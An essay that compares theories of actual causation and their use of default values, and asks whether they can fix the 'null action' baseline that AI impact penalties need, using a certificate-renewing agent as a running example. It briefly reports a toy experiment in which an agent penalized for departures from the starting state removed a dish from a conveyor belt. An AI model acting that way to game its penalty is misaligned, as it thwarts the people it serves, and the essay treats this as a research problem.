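# Default states and normality in theories of actual causation, and whether they can define a null action for AI systems

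## Causal models, default values and the idea of a null action

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and its cause, such as a forest fire and the lightning strike that started it, or Victoria's death and Paula's poison. It differs from a general law such as "lightning causes fires", which can hold even in a year without fires. People mostly ask about actual causation after the fact, when they want to know who or what was responsible.

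Theories of actual causation usually start from how one event depends on another, for example whether the forest would have burned without the lightning. Several also divide the states of things into default values, which one expects when nothing intervenes or when things go as they normally do, and deviant values, which are all the others.

Designers of AI systems also have a use for default values. Some methods for limiting an AI system's harmful side effects compare the world after the system acts with the world as it would be if the system had done nothing. That comparison needs a null action, the one behaviour that counts as doing nothing. The null action looks easy to choose for a stone, but not for software that reads messages, runs tools and answers people. It would be useful if a theory of causation could identify it.

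### Variables, equations and interventions

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, defines a causal model as a set of variables together with a set of equations among them. A variable usually stands for something that may or may not happen, with 1 for "it happens" and 0 for "it does not". In the stock example, L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. Either source of fire is enough, so the equation is

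FF = max(L, M)

The equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. L and M are set first, and FF then takes the larger value. If a campfire starts the forest fire instead, we cannot infer anything about lightning or matches.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it are then recomputed. Suppose the arsonist drops a match on a day without lightning, so that L = 0, M = 1 and FF = 1. Setting M = 0 and leaving L unchanged gives FF = 0. The fire therefore counterfactually depends on the match, meaning that it would not have happened if the match had not been dropped. Courts use the same idea, which they call the but-for test.

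Counterfactual dependence is too strict to define causation by itself. If lightning strikes and a match is dropped on the same day, and either alone would burn the forest, then the fire doesn't depend on either one. The but-for test therefore counts neither as a cause, which is absurd. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition, the starting point for much later work, loosens the test by allowing some other variables to be changed before checking for dependence. If M is held at 0, so that the match isn't dropped, the fire does depend on the lightning. The altered world in which neither event happens and the forest stands is called a witness, meaning a world where the cause has been changed and which shows that the effect depended on it.

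The definition has to limit which changes are allowed. For example, suppose an assassin poisons a drink while a backup assassin stands ready in case the first one loses his nerve. If we could freely assume that the first assassin didn't act, the backup's readiness would count as a cause of the death, even though she played no part in it. Rival definitions differ mainly in which changes they allow.

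Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once the variables of a causal model have been chosen, which equations are correct is a matter of fact, because interventions could in principle test them. The choice of variables is not a matter of fact in the same way. For example, a traffic engineer might attribute a car crash to the road design, while a sociologist might attribute it to the pub beside the highway, and each can build a sound model that includes their preferred factor.

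### Equal equations, unequal verdicts

A second example, which philosophers call bogus prevention, raises a problem. An assassin has poison but decides not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this decision, adds an antidote to the coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, since there was no poison for it to neutralise.

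*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) compares the example of the assassin and the bodyguard with the forest fire example. Let A be 1 if the assassin does not add the poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives.

| | Forest fire | Bogus prevention |
|---|---|---|
| First variable | L = 1: lightning strikes | A = 1: the assassin leaves the poison out |
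| Second variable | M = 1: the arsonist drops a match | B = 1: the bodyguard adds antidote |
| Equation | FF = max(L, M) | VS = max(A, B) |
| What happened | L = 1, M = 1, FF = 1 | A = 1, B = 1, VS = 1 |
| Did the second event cause the outcome? | Yes | Most people say no |

The two models are the same except for the letters, so the 2005 definition treats them alike. If A is set to 0, there is poison in the coffee and survival depends on the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must give the same result for B as for M. This is the isomorphism problem. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from cases of this kind that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

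The problem would remain if A were recoded so that 1 stood for an event rather than for an assassin's *not* doing something. Recoding A changes how the equation is written, but not what depends on what. The mathematics doesn't specify which value is the event. Requiring 1 to mean "something happened" therefore adds information that the equations lack, and that information is close to what these theories add.

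A better reply is that the model has too few variables. If we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, the 2005 definition no longer counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because the antidote could affect survival only by neutralising poison, and it neutralised none. This resolves this pair of cases, but it relies on the choice of variables, which is the part of the model that the facts do not determine. Models with too few variables also remain in use. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), which develops algorithms for finding causes, includes an assassin-and-bodyguard case among its sanity checks. It notes that the Halpern–Pearl verdict on that case conflicts with intuition, and it identifies normality as the filter that would remove the unwanted cause.

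Defaults distinguish the two cases. Lightning and dropped matches are deviant, so the witness for the match, a forest with neither, is normal. The witness for the antidote requires poison in the coffee, but the default is for the assassin to leave it unpoisoned, since people do not typically poison coffee. A rule that admits only witnesses at least as normal as what actually happened will keep the match as a cause and can exclude the antidote.

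Theories of actual causation define a variable's default value in two ways. Some take it to be the state a thing keeps when left alone. Hitchcock's 2007 theory is one of these, and it uses defaults to identify self-contained causal networks, meaning those whose outcomes can be explained from within the network. Others take the default to be what is normal, and typically rank whole possible worlds by normality, where "normal" may cover what usually happens, what ought to happen, and how a thing is supposed to work.

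Theories in both families are more explicit about how to use defaults than about where to get them. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* lists the default and deviant values as one of the five components of a causal model, alongside the equations. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, examines several recent definitions that assume every variable has one value labelled default, and explicitly sets aside what determines the labels. That is reasonable for comparing definitions, but less helpful to someone who needs the label itself. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledged in 2011 that a modeller who adds defaults has to justify them as well as the equations and the variables, and that the several meanings of "normal" make this harder.

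### Why an impact penalty needs a null action

The label matters to AI designers because of side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the shortest path, because nothing in the reward protects the vase. Designers can't list in advance every object that a robot should leave intact. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied a general remedy called an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how far its effects depart from a baseline. With the right weight, the penalty exceeds the small gain from walking through the vase but still lets an agent told to make an omelette break eggs.

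Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with the obvious candidate, the world as it was when the agent started. In their toy sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and once the customer eats it, the starting state cannot be restored. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt, and in their experiments it did so with two of the three measures of departure they tried.

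The usual fix is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. This method needs a null action, which its users tend to specify by hand. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special "noop" action that has the same effect as the agent being off for that time step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the standard inaction policy as always taking an action that does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses an empty-set symbol for inaction and a baseline chosen so that inaction incurs no penalty.

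In a grid of squares this is harmless, since the programmer can put "stay" on the list of moves. Other settings have several candidates for the null action. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests an output that people would regard as doing nothing, such as an empty string of text. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids the choice by giving its model a separate set of dynamics for the world in which nobody deploys the agent. It also discusses Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to measure against an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether tool-using agents know when not to act, counts an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as holding back, but gives no credit to an agent that silently halts partway. The benchmark is meant to grade judgment, not to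 set a baseline, but an agent that says nothing and an agent that asks a question are doing different things, and either could arguably be described as not acting.

The choice of null action can greatly change how an agent's effects are judged. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the null action is to issue no commands, the baseline at every moment is a crash, and a spilled coffee is negligible by comparison. They suggest "following the road" as a better notion of inaction, but add that such a notion is hard to define without reference to the task.

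### Two tests for a theory of defaults

Any theory meant to identify the null action can be put to two tests. The first, the uniqueness test, is whether the theory picks out exactly one behaviour, rather than none or several. Having several defaults may not be a problem for a theory of causation, and Hitchcock allows a variable with more than two values to have more than one. It is a problem for an impact penalty, because the designer must then choose among the defaults or average over them, and the theory provides no basis for deciding.

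A theory passes the independence test if it can identify the null action without relying on the designer's view of what the system should do. This matters because impact penalties rest on the hope, as Naiff and Goel explain, that "have little impact" is an easier goal to give a machine than the full range of human values. If the designer must first know how the system ought to behave to define its null action, choosing the baseline brings back some of that difficulty. A theory that aims to pass can use facts about the machine or about what usually happens around it, but not the claim that something is the machine's job.

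It is easy to define a null action that passes only one test. A designer can always stipulate one, which makes it unique but wholly dependent on the designer. Defining it as "nobody deployed the system" requires no view about the system's duties, but this describes the system's absence, not its behaviour, and leaves open who or what would have done the work instead.

### An invented example: the lapsing certificate

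Take an AI agent that looks after a website's security certificate, the digital document that lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Certificates expire on a fixed date, and browsers turn visitors away from a site whose certificate has lapsed. Let C = 1 if the certificate is due to lapse, R = 1 if the agent renews it, and D = 1 if the site goes down. Then

D = C × (1 − R)

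Suppose that the certificate is due, the agent does not renew it, and the site goes down (C = 1, R = 0, D = 1). If R were 1 or C were 0, D would be 0. The outage therefore counterfactually depends on the expiry date and on the agent's omission in the same way, and the equation gives no reason to blame one over the other. Hitchcock describes a case of the same form, in which an assassin poisons the coffee, a bodyguard withholds the antidote, and the victim dies. Many people feel that the poisoning and the withholding are not equivalent, whether or not they would call an omission a cause.

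Besides renewing the certificate, the agent can stay silent or message a person. Both have R = 0, so the three variables do not distinguish them, and making R = 0 the default in a theory would not identify a single behaviour. The two also have different effects, because a message interrupts someone, who may then renew the certificate and keep the site up. The model would need another variable to represent that person's renewal.

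There are three candidates for the null action. Silence is what one would expect of idle software. Messaging a person leaves the decision with a human. Renewing the certificate is what the agent is there to do, though that argument relies on the designer's view of its job. The choice affects the agent's reward under an impact penalty that counts outages. If silence is the null action, an agent that lets the site go down incurs no penalty, and one that renews the certificate can be penalized for keeping the site up. If renewal is the null action, the silent agent is penalized.

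## How default and deviant values decide what counts as a cause

The expiry date and the agent's omission play the same role in the equation for the lapsing certificate. Default values can distinguish them, but only with a rule for using the defaults. Hitchcock's 2007 rule is the easiest to work through by hand, and it shows most clearly how relabeling a value as default or deviant can change what counts as a cause.

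### Hitchcock's rule

In Hitchcock's theory, a default is a state that a thing keeps when left alone. We need a theory to identify these states, though common sense is often enough. In Newton's physics, an object left alone keeps its velocity, so its current velocity is the default. In everyday biology, a living person stays alive unless something kills them, so being alive is the default. A physiologist might instead treat death as the default, because they know how much work a body does to stay alive.

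The default can also depend on an earlier state. In a model of the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is for Lazarus to stay dead.

Hitchcock adds some rules of thumb. Brief events tend to be deviant. For human actions, moving one's body is usually deviant and keeping still is the default. Deviant outcomes seem to need explaining, while default ones often do not. Defaults are often absences, but digestion, an ongoing process, also counts as a default because it continues on its own.

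The rule builds on what Hitchcock calls the principle of sufficient reason. Under this principle, a variable takes a default value whenever all its parents (the variables on the right-hand side of its equation) have default values. Hitchcock doesn't require every causal model to obey this principle. If a model breaks it, we assume that the model leaves out something whose deviant value would explain the outcome.

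To apply this to a possible cause X and an effect Y, we first find the network connecting them, which contains X, Y and every variable on a path from X to Y. We then check whether each variable in the network other than X takes its default value when its parents inside the network have their default values and its parents outside keep their actual values. If all of these variables do, the network is self-contained, and we can explain what happens in it without mentioning anything outside.

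Hitchcock's central claim is that in a self-contained network, X caused Y if and only if Y counterfactually depends on X. If the network is not self-contained, the rule does not determine whether X caused Y.

### The bodyguard who withholds the antidote

In the case of the withheld antidote, let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The default value of each is 0. The equation is

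D = A × (1 − B)

and what actually happens is A = 1, B = 0, D = 1.

The network from the poisoning to the death contains only A and D. Setting A to its default of 0, with B left at 0, gives D = 0, which is the default. The network is therefore self-contained. The death depends on the poisoning, so the poisoning is a cause.

The network from the bodyguard's omission to the death contains only B and D. B is already at its default of 0, and A stays at 1 because it lies outside the network. D therefore takes the deviant value 1, so the network is not self-contained. We can't explain the death by the bodyguard's inaction alone, since withholding an antidote does not kill someone who has not been poisoned.

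The death still depends on the omission, because the antidote would have saved the victim. Hitchcock calls this parasitic dependence, meaning that the omission matters only because the assassin started a deadly process. Philosophers disagree about whether such omissions are real causes, and Hitchcock deliberately leaves that open. The theory explains why the two agents seem different even to people who would call both causes.

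Parasitic dependence can also occur without omissions. If the bodyguard does give the antidote, the victim's survival depends on it parasitically, because the antidote helps only if there is a poison to counter. The victim's death also depends parasitically on digestion, without which the poison would not have reached the blood. Hitchcock uses this to explain why we call digestion a background condition and the poisoning a cause.

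Combining the two questions gives four possible results:

| | Network is self-contained | Network is not self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect depends on the event** | Cause (the assassin's poisoning) | Parasitic dependence (the withheld antidote) |
| **Effect does not depend on the event** | Not a cause (antidote added to unpoisoned coffee) | No verdict (a match dropped when lightning also strikes) |

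The bottom row contains bogus prevention and the forest fire, the two cases with the same equations. In bogus prevention, the victim survives even if the bodyguard adds no antidote, because there is no poison. Survival is the default, so the network is self-contained, and the lack of dependence means the antidote was not a cause. In the forest, the lightning starts a fire even if nobody drops a match. A fire is deviant, so the network is not self-contained, and the rule does not exclude the match as a cause.

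The rule doesn't establish that the match was a cause either. For that, Hitchcock relies on other definitions, such as Halpern and Pearl's. He also needs them for cases where a backup is ready, so the rule covers only some cases of causation. It also gives a doubtful answer when two bodyguards each add enough antidote to coffee that really is poisoned. The victim would survive without either one of the antidotes, so each network is self-contained and neither bodyguard counts as having saved the victim. Hitchcock, who credits an anonymous referee with the objection, replies that people are less sure about this case than about two assassins. He adds that in a more detailed model, with variables for the state of the coffee after each antidote, whichever bodyguard acted first would count as having saved the victim.

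### The certificate, calculated twice

In the certificate example, C stands for the certificate expiring, R for its renewal and D for an outage, with D = C × (1 − R). The certificate expired, nobody renewed it and the site went down, so the actual values are C = 1, R = 0 and D = 1. Suppose the site was up the day before, so its default is to stay up (D = 0). The network from R to D contains only R and D, and C stays at its actual value of 1.

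Suppose first that not renewing is the agent's default. Setting R to 0 gives

D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1

An outage is deviant, so the causal network connecting the agent's silence to the outage is not self-contained. The outage therefore depends on the silence only parasitically, as the victim's death depended on the withheld antidote.

Now suppose that renewing is the default. Setting R to 1 gives

D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0

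The site stays up, which is its default, so the network is self-contained. The outage depends on the agent's silence, so the silence is a cause of the outage in the full sense.

Both calculations use the same equation, events and counterfactuals. Under either label, the site would have stayed up if the agent had renewed the certificate. Changing only the label on R makes the agent count as a cause, which it did not under the first label.

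If a certificate's default is not to be due (C = 0), the expiry is a cause in both calculations. The network from C to D is then self-contained, because D = 0 when C = 0. R lies outside this network, so the test uses what the agent actually did and ignores R's default.

The other labels also affect what counts as a cause. A certificate expires if left alone, so one could argue that C = 1 is the default. In that case, the network from C to D is not self-contained. If silence is also the default, the outage depends only parasitically on both the expiry and the silence, and the model contains no full cause of it.

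Someone who runs websites might also think about them as the physiologist thinks about bodies, and hold that a site goes down unless people keep it running. If outage and silence are both defaults, the network from R to D is self-contained, and silence becomes a cause again. Hitchcock's rule therefore excuses the silent agent only if silence is labelled as the default and the outage as deviant.

### Hall's reductions

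In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) argues that the most philosophically interesting problem for standard theories based on structural equations is that they don't distinguish default states from deviations. Under Hall's own rule, one event causes another if the second depends on the first, either in the actual situation or in a "reduction" of it. A reduction is a simpler situation that still obeys the equations, in which some deviant values are returned to their defaults and everything else, including the cause and the effect, stays as it actually was.

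Early preemption, where one cause acts before a backup can, shows how this works. An assassin poisons the coffee and the victim dies. A backup assassin had come with poison of her own and would have used it if the first had not acted. Let K be 1 if the backup comes prepared, A be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if the backup poisons it, and D be 1 if the victim dies:

B = K × (1 − A)

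D = max(A, B)

The backup came (K = 1), the assassin poisoned the coffee (A = 1), the backup did not act (B = 0), and the victim died (D = 1). If A were 0, B would be 1 and the victim would still die, so the death does not depend on the assassin. But we can form a reduction by returning K to its default of 0, so that the backup never came. The assassin still poisons the coffee and the victim still dies, but now setting A to 0 would leave the victim alive. The death depends on the assassin in this reduction, so the assassin caused it.

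The backup's preparation doesn't become a cause in the same way. It would make a difference to the death only if the assassin did nothing. But if A is 0 and K is 1, the backup poisons the coffee, which she did not actually do, and a reduction can remove deviant events but not add them.

Hall's rule therefore decides a case that Hitchcock's rule leaves open, but only if the model includes the variable K. Hitchcock models the story with only the variables A, B and D, and the equation B = 1 − A. His model has no variable for the backup's preparation, so we cannot remove the backup while leaving the assassin's act in place.

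In the lapsing certificate case, Hall's rule counts the agent's silence as a cause because the outage depends on it in the actual situation. Labeling the silence default or deviant doesn't change this, because the labels matter under Hall's rule only when that dependence is missing.

*Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples* (Hitchcock 2009) answers Hall's criticism of the structural-equation approach, then presents counterexamples to Hall's new theory and diagnoses what goes wrong in them. *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2022) cites this reply when listing Hall's theory among those that give the wrong verdict on two cases. In the first, a tornado sends Aunt Em running to the storm cellar and destroys her house, and the theory implies that the tornado is a cause of her survival. In the second, a switch sends current to a lamp through the left wire instead of the right,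 and the theory implies that the switch's position is a cause of the lamp's being lit, although either wire would have lit it.

A variation on the lamp shows how reductions can lead to such a verdict. Suppose that each wire has its own power supply, both supplies are on, and the switch points left. The lamp is lit, and it would also be lit if the switch pointed right. In the reduction where the right-hand supply is off, its default state, the lamp is still lit through the left wire but would go out if the switch pointed right. Hall's rule therefore counts the switch's position as a cause. We made the same move when we removed the backup assassin and correctly identified the other assassin as a cause of the victim's death. It is hard to see how the default labels alone could forbid the move for the lamp but allow it for the assassin, since "off" looks like as good a default for a power supply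 as "absent" is for a backup assassin.

### Maudlin's laws of inertia

Neither Hitchcock's rule nor Hall's requires a particular source for the defaults. Maudlin's *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004) proposes that defaults come from laws with the same form as Newton's laws of motion.

Maudlin imagines a particle at rest in a world where Newton's laws hold and forces act only over tiny distances. A second particle comes close, no other does, and the first begins to move. We can be certain the second particle caused the movement. Now suppose the area is full of machines that might have launched a replacement if the second particle had strayed from its path. We no longer know what would have happened without the collision, but we are just as certain about the cause. We can identify it without that counterfactual because Newton's first law implies that a particle at rest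 stays at rest unless a force acts on it, and only the second particle was close enough to exert one.

Maudlin calls a set of laws quasi-Newtonian if some of them describe a thing's inertial behaviour, meaning what it does when nothing acts on it, and the rest describe what makes it deviate and how. Under such laws, causes are the things that produce deviations. The basic laws of physics may not have this form, but Maudlin thinks people look for generalisations that do, because they make prediction easier. We expect people to stay alive from one day to the next, so we look for a cause when someone dies but not when they survive another day.

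One of Maudlin's examples is a computer, which has an inertial state or inertial motion that depends on the program it is running and continues until someone uses the keyboard or mouse. This is awkward for the certificate example, because an agent left alone may still do a good deal. If its program renews certificates on a schedule, renewing is part of its inertial motion and failing to renew is the deviation. If the program waits for instructions, doing nothing is inertial.

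The choice of system also matters. Maudlin discusses an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott, in which someone catches a cricket ball that was flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people first deny that the catch prevented the ball from hitting the window. When McDermott points out that either the catcher or the wall must have protected the window, and that the ball never reached the wall, most people change their minds and credit the catcher.

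Maudlin's explanation is that people divide the scene in two ways. If we treat the window and the wall as one system, a "protected window", its inertial state is to remain untouched. A cricket ball does not threaten that system, so nothing needed to prevent a hit. If we treat the window as a separate system, the ball threatens it and the catcher removes the threat. The same counterfactuals hold under both divisions, and Maudlin regards both as legitimate.

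We can do the same with the website. If we treat the site and its renewal agent as one system, a "maintained site", its inertial state is to stay up. An expiry date does not threaten this system, so an outage means something inside it has gone wrong, and the agent's inaction is an obvious candidate. If we treat the site and the agent as separate systems, the expiry is the threat, and the agent is merely something that could have stopped it. These two descriptions roughly match the two calculations under Hitchcock's rule. Laws of inertia can justify a choice of default once we have decided what the system is, but that decision settles much of the dispute.

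Maudlin calls the proposal a sketch and doubts that any general rule can identify remote causes, which work through a chain of other events. A basketball player who passes to the scorer gets credit for an assist, even if a teammate would otherwise have caught the ball and scored. A greeter who directs a customer to one car salesman gets no credit for the sale if another salesman would have made it. Maudlin argues that the two cases can have the same counterfactual structure, and that our practices for giving credit explain the difference.

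### Gallow's rules for tracing a process

Gallow is more optimistic about a general rule, and offers a procedure for following an event's effects step by step. Each step compares a variable's actual value with an alternative, such as the food's being poisoned with its being unpoisoned. The step is deviant if the alternative is more of a default than what actually happened, and otherwise it is a default step. We begin with the possible cause, switch it to its alternative value in the equations of the variables it directly affects, and see which of them change. We then continue from those variables. Four restrictions apply:

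1. Work outwards from the cause, deciding about a variable's parents before deciding about the variable itself.
2. When several parents of a variable are already on the trace, switch them all together. Include the variable only if it changes as a result.
3. Include every deviant step that the other rules allow.
4. Default steps are optional. But after including one, include every further step that follows from it until they all come together again in a single variable.

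If a trace built this way reaches the effect, and no part of the starting point is unnecessary, the starting point caused the effect.

Two of Gallow's cases with matching equations show the difference that defaults make. In one, a British agent gives poison to a president's chef. An American agent who was planning to use explosives sees this and abandons the plan. The president eats the poisoned food and dies. The trace runs from the British agent to the food to the death. We may leave out the American's failure to set off the explosives because it is a default step, so the British agent counts as a cause of the death.

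In the tornado case, the destruction of the house is deviant, so the third rule requires us to include it along with Aunt Em's move to the cellar. To check whether the trace reaches her survival, we must then switch both together and imagine her outside the cellar with the house intact. She survives in that situation too, so the trace stops before that point, and the tornado did not cause her survival.

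Counterfactual dependence is always enough for causation in Gallow's theory, because we can include every step, default or deviant. The silent agent is therefore a cause of the outage under either label, as it is for Hall. Gallow also shows that Hitchcock's rule follows from the tracing rules when every variable in a self-contained network has exactly one default value and either the cause or its alternative is a default. Outside self-contained networks, Gallow counts parasitic dependence as causation, while Hitchcock takes no position.

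The agent's label starts to matter to Gallow's rules once there is a backup. Suppose that the certificate is due, the agent renews it, and the site stays up. A backup script would have renewed the certificate if the agent had not. Let S be 1 if the script renews it, with a default of 0:

S = 1 − R

D = C × (1 − R) × (1 − S)

The actual values are C = 1, R = 1, S = 0 and D = 0. Did the agent's renewal keep the site up?

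If not renewing is the agent's default, its renewal is a deviant starting point. The script's idleness is a default step, so we may leave it out. Switching only R to 0 then gives D = 1, an outage. The trace therefore reaches the site's staying up, and the agent gets credit for keeping it up.

If renewing is the agent's default, the trace begins with a default step, and the fourth rule requires us to include the script. We then have to switch R to 0 and S to 1 together. D remains 0, so the trace never reaches it, and the agent's renewal did not cause the site to stay up. Again, changing the label on one variable reverses the verdict, and this time the agent gets no credit for work it did because that work was its default.

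### The labels come first

All four theories need someone to supply the defaults. Hitchcock thinks the right labels are usually fairly straightforward, which is plausible for cases involving poisoners and bodyguards. Hall suggests tests for finding an object's default state, but the rule about reductions works with any set of labels. Maudlin gives the fullest account of where defaults come from, but it still depends on how we divide the world into systems.

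Gallow offers only rough signs of a default, such as whether it feels natural to describe a state as "nothing happened". People could sensibly disagree about whether "nothing happened" describes an agent letting a certificate lapse. An earlier paper by Gallow, *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, acknowledges that no theory using defaults is complete until it can identify them independently. It avoids the problem by using diagrams of simple neurons and assuming that a neuron's default is not to fire.

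## Whether an AI system has a resting state

Ideally, we would find the default in the AI system itself. A stone left alone lies still, and we learn this by studying stones, without asking what they ought to do. If an AI system had a similar resting state, we could use it as the null action without relying on anyone's view of the system's job.

We can't do without defaults, as Hall points out, because even a simple counterfactual relies on one. Suppose a girl throws a rock and breaks a window. We say that the window would have survived if she hadn't thrown it. But there are many ways of not throwing a rock, including walking up to the window and hitting it with a stick. We ignore possibilities like that and imagine her standing idle.

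If R has only two values, R = 0 (not renewing) covers both staying silent and sending a message to a person. Someone has to choose between these before we can say what would have happened "had the agent not renewed", but the variable doesn't show that choice.

### Four tests for a default

One test for a thing's default state is what it would do if nothing acted on it. This works for Newton's particles, but Hall accepts that it fails for people. If nothing acted on a person, they would have no air and would soon die, yet we usually treat being alive as the default. The test works for people only if we first count air and food as part of the background.

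Hall and Hitchcock had people, neurons and rocks in mind, so applying their tests to software is an extrapolation. If nothing at all acted on an AI agent, it would have no electricity and would not run. If we count electricity as background and prompts as interference, whether the agent has a resting state depends on the program, as it did for Maudlin's inertial motion. Even for one program, the answer can depend on whether we treat the computer's clock as part of the agent or as something that acts on it.

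A second test defines a thing's resting state as what it would do without changing. Hall raises the difficulty that a swinging pendulum changes position all the time, and a hand would have to hold it still at the top of its swing. We could say that the pattern of swinging stays the same, but then we need to know which pattern to look for. Maudlin imagines a particle whose natural motion is to move for a while, pause, and then move again at the same speed. Nothing disturbs this particle when it starts moving again. Software that starts up every hour to check a certificate is similar.

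A third test is whether a state persists once every part of the system is in it. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid is either occupied or empty, and its next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. A square with fewer than two occupied neighbours, or more than three, will be empty at the next step. An empty grid therefore stays empty, while a full grid empties in one step because every square has eight occupied neighbours. Only the empty state passes the test, which makes it a natural default.

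Maudlin nevertheless denies that the squares have inertial states. An occupied square has no tendency of its own to stay occupied or to become empty, and the whole three-by-three pattern around it causes its next state. This view is compatible with the persistence test, which identifies a resting state for the grid as a whole but does not establish what one square would do by itself while its neighbours are active.

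The persistence test can't determine whether a rock's presence in a sealed room is the default. If nothing else is going on, the rock will stay where it is, but if the room had been empty, it would also have stayed empty.

The fourth test is Hitchcock's rule of thumb that moving one's body is usually deviant. A default need only be compatible with a lack of motion. If a girl dances instead of throwing a rock, her not throwing is still a default even though she is moving, because she could also stand still without throwing it.

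This rule relies on defining a default as a state a thing keeps when left alone. That definition does not settle every case either, as the physiologist's view of life and death shows. Hitchcock considers letting only genuine laws of nature set the defaults, but doubts that a theory that excludes everyday beliefs would match everyday judgments about causes.

Software has no body, so we would have to decide what counts as bodily motion. If we choose calls to outside tools, then not renewing the certificate is a default, but so is writing a long and insulting reply to a customer, because that takes no tools. If we count writing as motion too, the only default is to call no tools and write nothing. That seems a sensible choice, but it doesn't follow from the rule.

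### A world where nothing rests

Hall describes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. Each cell has one of four colours, and none of the colours is inert. If a cell is red, "had this cell not been red" could mean that it had any of the other three colours, and the rules give no reason to choose one over another.

To see why this matters, take an invented rule under which each cell's next colour depends only on the present colour of the cell to its left:

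| Left-hand cell now | This cell next |
|---|---|
| Red | Green |
| Green | Blue |
| Blue | Green |
| Yellow | Red |

No colour is stable, since an all-red grid turns green, an all-green grid turns blue, an all-blue grid turns green, and an all-yellow grid turns red. Suppose the left-hand cell is red, so the next cell turns green. Whether the next cell would still have turned green if the left-hand cell had not been red depends on which colour replaces red. It would have with blue, but not with green or yellow.

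A theory of causation can handle this. On Hitchcock's definition, an effect counterfactually depends on a cause if at least one alternative to the cause would have changed the effect, so the green cell depends on the red one. Hitchcock admits that variables with several values raise a further question about how much dependence, and what kind, causation requires, and he does not fully answer it.

An impact penalty cannot as easily rely on the fact that at least one alternative would have made a difference, because it needs a single baseline to determine how much to subtract. If an agent painted the left-hand cell red, it changed the next cell compared with a baseline in which the left-hand cell was green, but not compared with one in which the left-hand cell was blue.

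Worlds without a resting state need not be rare. Maudlin considers a variant of the Game of Life in which a coin toss decides what follows each of the 512 possible three-by-three patterns. An empty grid then has a one-in-two chance of staying empty, and a full grid has the same chance of staying full. By the persistence test, half of these worlds have exactly one uniform resting state, a quarter have two, and a quarter have none. In the worlds with none, a uniform grid would alternate between full and empty forever.

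### Tokens and the end of a turn

A language model resembles the four-colour automaton, but with tokens in place of colours and far more of them. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model always has to supply some token, so "had it not written this token" leaves every other token as an alternative.

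The most probable token is not a reliable choice of null action, because a model may usually write something that has large effects. Persistence doesn't identify the right token either. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and each repetition makes another more likely. That state sustains itself, but few people would say that a program filling the screen with the same sentence is doing nothing.

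A better candidate is the token that marks the end of the model's turn. When a chat model produces it, the surrounding software stops running the model until new input arrives, much as a particle at rest stays at rest until a force moves it.

This resting state belongs to the model and its software together. If the software ignored the marker and ran the model again, the model would have to produce another token. Some agents do run in a similar loop, where a program calls the model again every few minutes whether or not anybody has written to it, so the end of a turn is only a pause.

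The end-of-turn token also does not distinguish between the certificate agent's options. The agent can renew the certificate and end its turn, message a person and end its turn, or end its turn immediately. The text generator comes to rest in all three cases. Only the third is a plausible null action, because the agent produced nothing before the token.

Suppose the agent ends its turn immediately, so the certificate lapses and the site goes down. Silence could still be the null action, since doing nothing can have terrible results. But only the text generator has stopped. The certificate is still approaching its expiry date, when the site will change state. If we treat the site and its agent as one system, as Maudlin does with the window and the wall, then no token puts that system at rest, because the site stays up only while the agent keeps renewing its certificates.

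### Stopping halfway through a task

Resting states are harder still to find when an agent is already at work. Hitchcock contrasts Newton's physics, where an object's default is to keep its current velocity, with Aristotle's, where the default velocity would be zero because objects come to rest unless something keeps pushing them. Hitchcock calls a variable of the Newtonian kind inertial. If V is the object's velocity, its default at a later time t′ is its value at an earlier time t:

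Def(V at t′) = V at t

Experiments show that Newton was right about moving objects, but it is not clear what experiment could show whether an AI agent's default is to carry on or to stop. Suppose the agent renews the certificate by removing the old one and then installing the new one, and it has completed only the first step. On the Newtonian view, its default is to carry on and install the new certificate, so R = 1, while on the Aristotelian view its default is to stop, so R = 0.

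Suppose the agent halts and the site goes down. Under Hitchcock's rule, whether the halt is a full cause of the outage depends on which of these views we adopt, just as the result for the silent agent depended on the label on R.

"Carrying on" is also ambiguous. The agent could carry on by finishing the command it is writing, finishing the renewal, or going on to the next website on its list. An object has only one velocity at a given moment, but an agent may be engaged in several tasks at once, some of them parts of others.

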